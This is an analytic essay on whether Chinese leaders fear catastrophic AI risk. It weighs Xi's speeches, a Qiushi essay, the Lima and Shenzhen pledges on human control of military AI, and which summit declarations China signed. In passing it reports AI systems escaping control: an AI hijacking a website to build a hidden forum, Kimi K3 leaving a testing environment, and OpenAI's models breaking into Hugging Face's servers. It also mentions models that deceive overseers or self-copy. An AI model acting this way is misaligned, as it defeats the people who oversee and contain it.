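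This omission is only weak evidence that the leadership doesn't care about catastrophe, because Chen runs an intelligence service and the list closely matches its work. The ministry also pays some attention to misbehaving AI. Four days after the essay, it released details of a case in which, according to the headline of 中新网's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), AI "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum".

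On 16 November *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan. After discussing deepfakes, cyberattacks on water and power systems, and military AI, Qing called it "even more alarming" that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that, during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect. Qing added that major risks to human survival might even appear.

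*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The idea wasn't entirely new in official circles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had earlier mentioned loss-of-control risks to "human survival and development". *Qiushi* brought that language to more senior readers.

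Qing's warning about human survival takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest concerns the gap between rich and poor countries, slow and fragmented international rules, and export controls. Qing's proposals are also mild for a threat to humanity's existence, and they don't include a slowdown. Qing says countries should set red lines and keep AI under human control, but should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

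Still, the journal seems to have published the sentence deliberately. On 27 November its website reprinted the essay's account of the dangers, including the warning about survival, but left out the proposals.

Qing's warning is also less useful as propaganda than an earlier commentary by Zhong on the same website. In July Zhong discussed loss of control at length, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the escape of OpenAI's models and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Qing criticised unnamed countries for export controls but described "frontier models" in general as the source of the danger. That could include Chinese models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British testing environment in August.

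### What officials hear and what foreigners hear

Beijing doesn't seem to talk about catastrophe only to impress foreigners. If it did, its warnings should be frequent in English and rare in Chinese, and the record doesn't fit that pattern well.

Foreigners heard some of the most vivid language first. In 2023, three years before Xi's public remark about loss of control, Zhang Jun told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But other senior officials said very little to foreign audiences about catastrophic risk. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" without naming a catastrophe it should prevent.

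Some of the most specific warnings were in Chinese documents for Chinese readers. In a 2024 document, TC260 told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The document covered subversion and "core socialist values" at greater length.

Statements about catastrophic risk differ more clearly between experts and leaders than between Chinese and English texts. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, published a report on frontier AI in both languages. Its experts wrote of risks to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research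 and advisory organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter concludes that experts, and not yet political leaders, were driving the conference's discussion of frontier risks.

The central government has been more willing to name a particular kind of misuse. Its arms-control white paper of 27 November 2025, also in both languages, described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber weapons don't mention risks from AI. China had recently helped host an international workshop on AI and chemical safety, so the passage may partly have been meant to advertise that work.

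Other worries also compete for officials' attention. Sheehan reports that fear of job losses has risen sharply over the past two years, and that the Party now also worries about public anxiety over them.

A text in Chinese isn't necessarily frank. Chinese officials know that foreigners translate *Qiushi*, and an essay there about global governance may be written to teach cadres how to argue China's case abroad.

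### Three studies of expert opinion

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared public statements by experts and officials in the US and China. They found that experts in both countries worried about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and used the results to choose further terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured senior academics and officials, and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security.

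The study can show that such statements exist but not how common they are. A search that keeps only warnings could produce the same list whether 1% or half of a country's experts were worried. Wasil and Durgin say that they did not aim to be systematic and left out debates about how likely these risks are.

Of the study's seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, four come from scientists and three from TC260, and two of the TC260 quotations are about forbidden content. Three of the five American quotations come from members of Congress, but none of the Chinese ones comes from a Politburo member. The study is therefore better evidence that Chinese and American scientists share some fears than that the two governments do.

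Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks closely at three people over several years: Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. They were chosen because they were among the most vocal on safety but less familiar in the West, so they are a poor sample of Chinese scientists. Still, following individuals shows what a warning can mean in practice.

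Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later argued that it was better to build stronger defenses than to limit AI's capabilities, but his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Zhang said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary, but he meant that neural networks were unpredictable, not that machines were seeking power. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

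Logogram argues that Chinese remarks about catastrophic AI risk are not mainly a show for foreigners, because most of the sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Logogram accepts that some experts may talk about safety to look like members of a global class of far-sighted thinkers.

The third study is a 58-page report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released on 24 November 2025. CAICT works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and helps write national AI standards. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It rated loss of control of a future general AI "medium-low priority" despite its very high severity, because its near-term likelihood and technological maturity were low. Data leaks from chatbots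 ranked higher, as a medium priority. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

This ranking does little for China's image as a responsible power, so it probably wasn't meant as diplomacy. It may reflect fairly well what one influential part of the bureaucracy actually thought at the end of 2025. But a ministry that promotes industry might well be less worried than others, and the ranking could soon be out of date. CAICT wrote it before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and an escape of that kind should raise CAICT's scores for both likelihood and maturity.

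### The hopeful reading and the sceptical one

MIRI's memo makes the hopeful case by collecting statements. Of the thirteen entries in the October 2026 version, eight quote Chinese leaders, government bodies or a declaration that China signed. Three of those eight describe AI getting beyond human control: Xi's speech, Zhang Jun's speech and TC260's latest framework. Most of the other five are calls for international rules or cooperation. The memo's remaining entries concern scholars and the institute some of them lead, and Zeng Yi is the subject of three.

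MIRI set out to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its list is reasonable evidence of that, but weaker evidence of fear. MIRI seems to have become more careful about this. In the July version of the memo, it introduced Xi's words by claiming that he had "warned that AI could escape human control". By October it had removed the claim and just quoted him.

Sheehan made a better argument in 2024 by tracing how concern spread over time. It began among elite scientists around 2020, spread to ministry advisers and then appeared in documents from the top of the Party. The 2026 statements continue that trend. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have kept repeating its 2023 formula about human control, without adding references to loss of control or human survival.

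Sceptics can answer that all these passages come from a much larger body of text about growth. The Carnegie Endowment describes a State Council plan from August 2025 that aims for AI applications to reach 90% of large parts of the economy in five years. Nobody appears to have measured what share of official Chinese writing on AI deals with catastrophe, but it is probably tiny. The same people are also quoted repeatedly. Sheehan quotes the same line from a 2021 paper as Wasil and Durgin do, and Zeng's comparison of people with ants appears in both Wasil and Durgin's study and MIRI's memo.

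The small share is a weaker objection than it seems, because a government can fear a disaster and still write mostly about factories and hospitals. The more important question is whether a government without that fear would have written the same warnings. The sceptics' objection about timing is more serious. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth as leaders' view of China's technological and economic position has changed. If they are right, leaders may talk more about safety when they feel strong and less when they feel they are falling behind.

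Lu explains the 2026 warnings similarly. When Chinese models lagged, leaders treated the dangers of advanced models as distant. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing had more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shared their concerns. But a country with more capable models also has more to fear from them. Either explanation would account for more warnings in 2026, so we can't use the timing to distinguish between them.

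Private conversations may be more informative. Zhuang reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing AI development. They said this even though the official reply to Amodei's proposal had been hostile, so they were not just repeating the official position. However, people who talk to American researchers may be unusually sympathetic to American worries, and they may influence policy without having the power to decide it.

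### How much each statement is worth

All these statements do poorly on most of the five tests. They require little sacrifice, outsiders can't check the beliefs behind them, and leaders can stop repeating them at any time. Diplomacy is also an obvious motive. Xi's speech coincided with the launch of a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and a country that hosts such a body would want its leader to sound responsible whatever he believed.

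The statements differ mainly in the domestic drawbacks they might have for a government that was not worried about catastrophic risk. Xi's Shanghai speech could have such a drawback, since Schaefer expected it to lead to stricter testing before release, but Xi also asked for innovation and openness. Qing's warning in *Qiushi* had less authority than Xi's speech, but it was more specific, addressed Party officials and did not blame the danger on the United States.

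The ratios below are judgements, not measurements. They start from the same 40% estimate as the earlier examples.

| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after this statement alone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum, 2024 | 1.3 | 0.46 | An instruction, placed among threats to the public |
| Ding at Davos, 2025 | 1.05 | 0.41 | Vague, and useful diplomacy |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | 1.0 | 0.40 | Mostly about competition |
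| Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | 1.3 | 0.46 | Names loss of control, but also serves diplomacy |
| Chen's essay, 2026 | 0.9 | 0.38 | Leaves out loss of control, though the ministry's work partly explains this |
| *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | 1.5 | 0.50 | Names human survival to Party officials |

These six statements aren't independent. Qing, for example, presents Xi's July speech as the basis for China's approach. Treating them as independent would raise the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.61, but a combined likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems more reasonable and gives an estimate between 0.50 and 0.57. A sceptic who assigned a ratio of 1.1 to Xi's Shanghai speech, 1.2 to the *Qiushi* essay and 1 to each of the rest would reach 0.47.

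The scientists' warnings add little to this, since they mainly show what the Party tolerates, and CAICT's ranking pulls slightly the other way.

Hopeful and sceptical readers therefore disagree less about how much the statements are worth as evidence than their conclusions suggest, and much of their disagreement may come from what they believed beforehand. Statements alone would move a firm sceptic much further only if the Politburo named the danger and ordered a ministry to deal with it by a set date.

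## The 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions and later military pledges

Xi has endorsed a limit on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. After he met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents wanted humans to keep control over those decisions. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had said so. Xi commands the army, unlike the diplomats who usually speak for China on military AI.

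### What each government published

The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added three broader points: addressing the risks of AI systems, improving AI safety, and developing military AI prudently. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, included the nuclear sentence but left out the three broader points. About three and a half hours later, a ministry spokesperson included them in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

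| Point | White House | Main Chinese account | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese-language account by Xinhua reporters Han Mo and Yang Yijun also includes the nuclear sentence and omits the three broader points, so Beijing did not hide the sentence from domestic readers.

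Both governments placed the sentence about nuclear weapons in a passage about AI, but neither mentioned AI in the sentence itself. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit by adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

The Chinese account attributes the sentence to "the two Presidents". Xi's own remarks, which fill most of the text, mention AI only as a global challenge on which the two countries should cooperate. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noticed that the Mandarin version uses "I" in some of these remarks, so officials may have copied them from Xi's speech. The nuclear sentence isn't one of those first-person remarks. Xi agreed to it, but no published source shows that he argued for it.

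### Two years of Chinese reluctance

The idea of pledging human control over nuclear launch decisions came from the West. At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China and Russia did not, and in early May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, publicly urged them to make a similar promise.

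American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In July Beijing suspended separate nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Lima agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

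Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, avoided explaining what had changed. In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024), he told reporters only that the two sides did not have this agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, in 2023 and had it now. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, Sullivan said they would have to ask Beijing why.

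China's earlier refusals don't show that it wanted machines to launch its missiles. It prefers to discuss its no-first-use pledge, and because its arsenal is much smaller than America's, it has reason to say little about how it commands its nuclear forces. Beijing may also have disliked agreeing to a Western text, or have been saving the concession to trade for something else.

The timing counts slightly against that last explanation. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would honour the agreement. A government that saw the sentence purely as a bargaining chip might have saved it for the next president. But Beijing may have wanted to end the Biden years on good terms and show Trump that it could make deals, and agreeing to the sentence was an easy way to do both.

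### What the sentence would restrict

A nuclear command system does more than transmit a launch order. Satellites and radars look for missiles, and computers combine the data to estimate what is coming and where it will land. Officers check the warning and brief the leader, who chooses a response. The system must then authenticate the order and get it to the crews, even if bombs are already falling.

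Rautenbach (2022) notes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that nuclear command and control systems have used automation for decades. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers already use some older AI techniques in these systems, but that today's deep-learning models would pose larger and different problems. It also warns that fear of falling behind could lead these countries to adopt AI without verifying its reliability.

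The Lima sentence deals with one step in this chain. The Western promise of 2022 is much broader because it covers "informing" a decision as well as making it.

| Step | What AI might do | Lima sentence | Western promise of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify sensor data as an attack | Allows it | Requires human control where the step is critical |
| Decision support | Predict the enemy's next move and rank responses | Allows it | Requires human control where the step is critical |
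| Launch decision | Decide to fire | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Carrying out the order | Authenticate and route the order | Unclear | Requires human control where the step is critical |
| Flight | Steer the weapon to its target | Allows it | Unclear |

AI is most tempting for early warning. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, expects AI to speed up warning, characterise attacks better, and monitor the health of the command system during a crisis. It struggles to see why anyone would want to fight a nuclear war at machine speed. In a separate paper, the NTI distinguishes AI in command systems from autonomous nuclear weapons, such as a drone that carries a warhead. If a person ordered the drone to attack, it could navigate to its target on its own without contradicting the 2024 statement.

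A person can also make the final decision without having much control over it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI warning system assesses its data once an hour and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. Over 30 years it makes about 263,000 assessments, so it has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the people in the chain catch nine false alarms in ten, the chance that at least one gets past them is about 2.6%. If they come to trust the system and catch only half, the chance rises to about 12%. Both cases satisfy the Lima sentence because a human decides whether to launch, but a false alarm is almost five times as likely to get through in the second.

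This gap will matter more for China if it moves to launching on warning, because its leader would then have only minutes to judge a report that software may have written.

### Why the promise was cheap

No leader wants to give up the power to start a nuclear war, especially one who has purged generals to make sure the army obeys. Sullivan said he did not believe there was any imminent risk of somebody handing nuclear weapons over to AI. A leader gives up very little by promising not to do something that neither side was planning, whether or not he worries about AI.

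The Lima statement also has no legal force, and neither government has said what "human control" means. Outsiders can't check compliance either. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software runs in a command bunker. Even an inspector inside the bunker would have no easy way to tell how often the officer at the console questions the machine's output. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends that governments discuss the principle of human control while unofficial experts work out how to assure it in practice. The Lima text barely addresses how to assure it.

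The Lima promise rules out a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation. Such a system could have some military appeal for a country that has promised not to strike first, because an enemy might kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to deal with this problem. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could order the missiles to launch. The promise might still allow a system that leaves the decision to officers in this way. So China gave up only the most extreme form, and the Party's wish to keep its weapons under its own command would be reason enough to reject that.

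### Why it was more than nothing

The strongest point in its favour is that Beijing had previously avoided this wording. If the wording had no downside and brought some goodwill, China could have offered it in 2022, at Woodside or in Geneva. The delay suggests that officials saw some disadvantage in accepting it, perhaps a loss of diplomatic leverage or secrecy. However, a government unconcerned about AI risk would face much the same disadvantages as a concerned one.

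Xi's agreement could also affect the army, because an officer who openly proposed automatic launch would now be contradicting him. A weapons institute might drop such a project without being told to. A leader's words can work as an order in this way, but these are vague enough that the same institute could cite the Lima statement in support of an AI that recommends a launch to a human.

The Biden administration had gone further at home in October 2024, when its guidance accompanying a national security memorandum on AI prohibited replacing human control over nuclear use. China appears to have published no comparable instruction to its forces. The army may have a secret one, but foreigners can't give Beijing credit for it without seeing it.

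China's defence ministry has at least adopted similar language. On 24 September 2026 a journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that American forces were using AI widely in their operations. Jiang replied that humans must lead military uses of AI and that weapons must always remain under human control, according to Sina Finance (2026). This wording covers all weapons, so it is broader than the Lima sentence. But Jiang was answering a question about American conduct, and a Chinese officer can easily make a demand that would restrict the United States more than China.

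Sullivan defended the Lima agreement mostly on diplomatic grounds. He said that "you need to start somewhere", and that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on basically anything in these areas. On that view, the agreement was worthwhile even if neither president was afraid of AI. It might make later agreements easier to reach, but that would not show what Xi believes.

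### UN votes and treaty reviews

Votes at the United Nations provide little further evidence. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. Such resolutions aren't binding, so a nuclear power gives up almost nothing by voting in favour. A vote against is also hard to interpret, because a government may agree that humans should control launches but object to other countries having a say in how it commands its weapons.

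Support for such texts is also too common to show which governments are worried. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by a campaign group, reports that more than four in five UN members supported the resolution. Few of them own weapons that it would affect.

The resolutions a country drafts itself are somewhat more informative, since drafting and lobbying take effort. At the end of October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, the fourth China had submitted since 2021. It urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet. This serves China's campaign against export controls. A few weeks earlier, a Chinese arms-control official had also paired arms control with the peaceful use of technology,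 China Daily reported in *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China may care about both chips and nuclear accidents, but at the UN it has worked hardest for the cause that helps its industry.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences are a more natural place for Beijing to go beyond Lima. The three Western powers made their promise at the 2022 conference, and members met again in 2026. Repeating the Lima sentence there would add little beyond a larger audience. A promise that also covered early warning and decision support would be a stronger signal, because those are the parts of the system the army has real reasons to automate.

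### What Bessent heard in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on something much broader than the Lima sentence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

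- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

These are different promises. A drone that picks out and attacks one truck has made a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part. The other two might not, because hitting a truck is not a major operation. They would also allow an AI to choose thousands of targets after a general had approved the campaign. All three require only that a human be "involved", which could mean an officer approving a list of targets in a few seconds. That is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed.

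The two governments use different names for the technology. Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. When a journalist asked about the term in September, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording and that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed. Nobody has said whether the pledge covers the ordinary image-recognition software that guides many drones.

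The Chinese account is narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. It also presents the statement as Xi's suggestion, whereas in 2024 the Foreign Ministry had described human control of nuclear decisions as the view of both presidents.

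After Lima, the Foreign Ministry left out the sentence on military AI in the morning and published it by noon, so an omission from a first account isn't a denial. But China doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's version in the two weeks after Shenzhen, although its military had a chance to. On 26 November a journalist mentioned the summit and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the spokesperson promised to help carry out the presidents' "important consensus" and did not mention AI.

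The two armed forces already have a channel that could turn the pledge into rules. Their working group on preventing crises held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In its summary, *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), China's Ministry of National Defense mentioned avoiding misjudgement but not AI. The meeting took place before Shenzhen, so the next one will be a better test. At the end of November neither side had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

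Bessent may have reported a private agreement accurately, or he may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a military promise. He had reason to present the trip as a success. Before the trip, he had said that Washington wanted a channel for reporting AI risks and an exchange on how to test models (Phoenix TV, 2026), and the military pledge was neither of these.

Suppose an observer first thinks there is a 70% chance that Xi agreed to what Bessent described. If he did, there might be a 40% chance that Beijing would say nothing about it in public for two weeks. If he didn't, the chance of silence would be higher, say 95%, because Beijing would rather not contradict Trump's team. The silence then lowers the observer's estimate from 70% to about 50%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why it would be rash either to count the pledge as Chinese policy or to dismiss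 it as Bessent's invention.

### Old fears of automatic war

Even a sincere fear of automated nuclear war might have nothing to do with frontier AI. In 1983, a Soviet warning system far less capable than a modern phone mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. Leaders who want a person to check such warnings may distrust computers because they make mistakes, without expecting any machine to deceive people or pursue goals of its own.

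Concern about AI in nuclear launch decisions overlaps somewhat with concern about catastrophic AI risk. A war that started because an advanced model misread a radar would be one of the worst possible AI accidents. Nuclear weapons are also an obvious way for an AI that had escaped control to kill huge numbers of people, so a government that feared such an AI would want to keep it away from them.

A government worried about catastrophic AI risk would want much more than the Lima and Shenzhen pledges. An AI outside the command system could still mislead the people inside it or help someone make a pathogen, and the pledges address neither danger. They don't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to test a model, delay it or keep its weights private, so China could fully honor both while its developers raced to build systems that nobody could control.

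The pledges therefore do badly on most of the five tests.

| Test | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost? | Very little; it rules out a system few leaders would want | Potentially a lot if it covers every military decision, but little if it covers only major operations |
| Does the cost differ by type? | Barely | Barely, as far as anyone can tell from the wording |
| What other motives explain it? | The Party's control of the army, stable relations with Washington | The same, plus limiting American military AI |
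| Can outsiders check it? | No | No, and Beijing hasn't confirmed the military part |
| How easily can China reverse it? | Easily in secret; dropping the wording would attract notice | Very easily, since there is no agreed text |

The Lima statement seems worth a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for concern about catastrophic AI risk in general, which would raise an initial estimate of 40% to 44%. Most of that weight comes from Beijing's earlier refusal and Xi's personal agreement. For concern about frontier models, a ratio of 1.05 seems generous. The Shenzhen pledge should also get about 1.05 until China confirms it. It shouldn't be counted as fully separate evidence from Xi's Shanghai speech four months earlier, because the only part Beijing has published repeats the speech's line about human control.

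## Summit declarations China signed and refused

Biden and Xi had only to agree with each other on the wording of their nuclear sentence, but at an international summit dozens of governments negotiate a text and each then decides whether to sign it. China has faced that choice at least seven times since 2023. It signed four of the texts and did not join three.

The texts come from two series of summits: the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which began in The Hague in February 2023, and the more general AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England that November. Official lists of countries accompany the texts from the general summits in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a copy of the Paris statement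 from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 states that backed the latest REAIM text. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, records what China and the United States did at all three REAIM summits.

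| Date | Text | What signatories agreed to | China signed | United States signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Recognise the risks of military AI and invite states to write national principles | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Study frontier risks together and build policies suited to each country | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, by leaders | Support AI safety institutes and link them in a network | No (not invited) | Yes |
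| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Work on thresholds for severe risk, aiming for proposals before the next summit | No | Yes |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Principles for military AI, including human control over nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Yes | No |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Audit trails, incident reporting and a responsible official in each government | No | No |
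| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Take note of voluntary projects | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul summit's hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so China's absence from the leaders' texts doesn't count as a refusal. Accounts conflict on whether China signed the ministers' statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) says Chinese representatives signed it, but the official list of 27 countries and the European Union doesn't include China.

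### What the signatures required

The Bletchley Declaration contains the strongest language on catastrophic risk that China has signed at a summit. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and of control problems when AI doesn't follow human intent. But signatories promised only to study the risks, cooperate, and develop policies that could differ by country, so a government could have done almost nothing since 2023 without clearly breaking the declaration.

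The other three texts that China signed require even less. The Hague text, REAIM (2023), mostly recognises problems and invites people to work on them. In the Paris statement's short passage on safety, signatories promise to keep addressing only one risk, the one to "information integrity". The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

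The texts China did not join are more specific. The ministers in Seoul said severe risks could come from models that help people make biological weapons, or that deceive their overseers and copy themselves without permission. They planned to work out what level of risk from a model would be too great, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. At A Coruña, REAIM (2026) recommended that armed forces keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents and appoint a national contact such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also mentioned loss of control, and warned that progress towards superintelligence could outpace methods for checking that AI is reliable.

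Even these recommendations are soft. At A Coruña, governments agreed to "consider" crisis hotlines and to explore visits to each other's facilities where feasible. All the texts are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a state could join without changing its behavior much. But an outsider could at least check whether a government has appointed the official.

### Host, company or content

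China may be signing the texts that contain nothing measurable and avoiding the rest. It might instead be reacting to who hosts the summit, who else signs or what Washington decides.

Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' meeting are the best comparison because their hosts and participants were much the same. Britain hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, and 25 of the 27 countries on the Seoul list had also been on the Bletchley one. The hosts also limited China's role both times. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for Bletchley's second day, although a Chinese vice minister attended. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement, which came six months later and was more specific.

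The first two summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) show a similar change. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first and were among the hosts of the second. China signed the first summit's text but not the second's, which RSIS (2025) considered a step up from the first. The number of supporting states hardly changed, from 57 according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* to 61 according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

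China signed the declaration in Paris while the United States refused, and the host, France, is a Western country, though India co-chaired the summit. This counts against two of the other explanations, that Beijing rejects everything that comes out of a Western capital and that it simply copies Washington.

The two summits of February 2026 are less helpful. China stayed out of the A Coruña text and endorsed the New Delhi one about two weeks later, so a change of mood in Beijing probably doesn't explain the difference. But Spain's summit was military and India's was civilian, and the United States made the same choice as China both times. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) also quotes delegates who gave a reason unrelated to AI, saying that tension between America and Europe had made countries hesitate. In The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip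 Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, which is closer to the content explanation.

The next table sorts the texts by who led them and what they cover. It omits leaders' texts that China was not invited to join, and adds two United Nations resolutions and an American declaration on military AI. According to the South China Morning Post, 45 countries, but not China, had joined that declaration, which contains ten measures, by November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit.

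| | General text | More specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Led by the United States or its allies | Signed: The Hague, Bletchley, Paris | Not signed: American military declaration, Seoul ministers' statement, Seoul Blueprint, A Coruña |
| Led by a developing country or adopted by the United Nations | Supported: New Delhi, two UN resolutions of 2024 | No clear case |

Of the seven texts in the top row, China signed the three general ones and did not sign the four specific ones. If it had picked three of the seven at random, the chance of picking exactly those three would be 1 in 35. That figure overstates the evidence that China avoids specific texts, because anyone sorting the texts already knows which ones China signed, and this may bias their judgment of which are general. Three of the four unsigned texts are also about military AI, which most militaries are reluctant to discuss with foreigners.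 For civilian AI, the only evidence that China avoids specific texts is the Seoul ministers' statement.

A bigger problem, at the bottom right of the table, is that all the specific texts came from the United States or its allies. The record therefore can't show whether China would accept similar wording from someone else.

### What a refusal can reveal

A signature on a weak declaration reveals very little when nearly every government signs. Refusing to sign is rarer, and may mean that a government expects others to hold it to what it signs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while preparing to violate it. A government that reads the wording and rejects some of it probably takes its signature more seriously than the Soviet Union did.

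Suppose, with invented figures, that governments that mean to keep their promises sign 90% of vague texts and 30% of specific ones, while governments that don't care about keeping them sign 90% and 70%. A signature on a vague text is then no evidence of good faith. A refusal to sign a specific text is about 2.3 times as likely from a government that means to keep its promises, and would raise the estimated probability that a government is of that kind from 50% to 70%.

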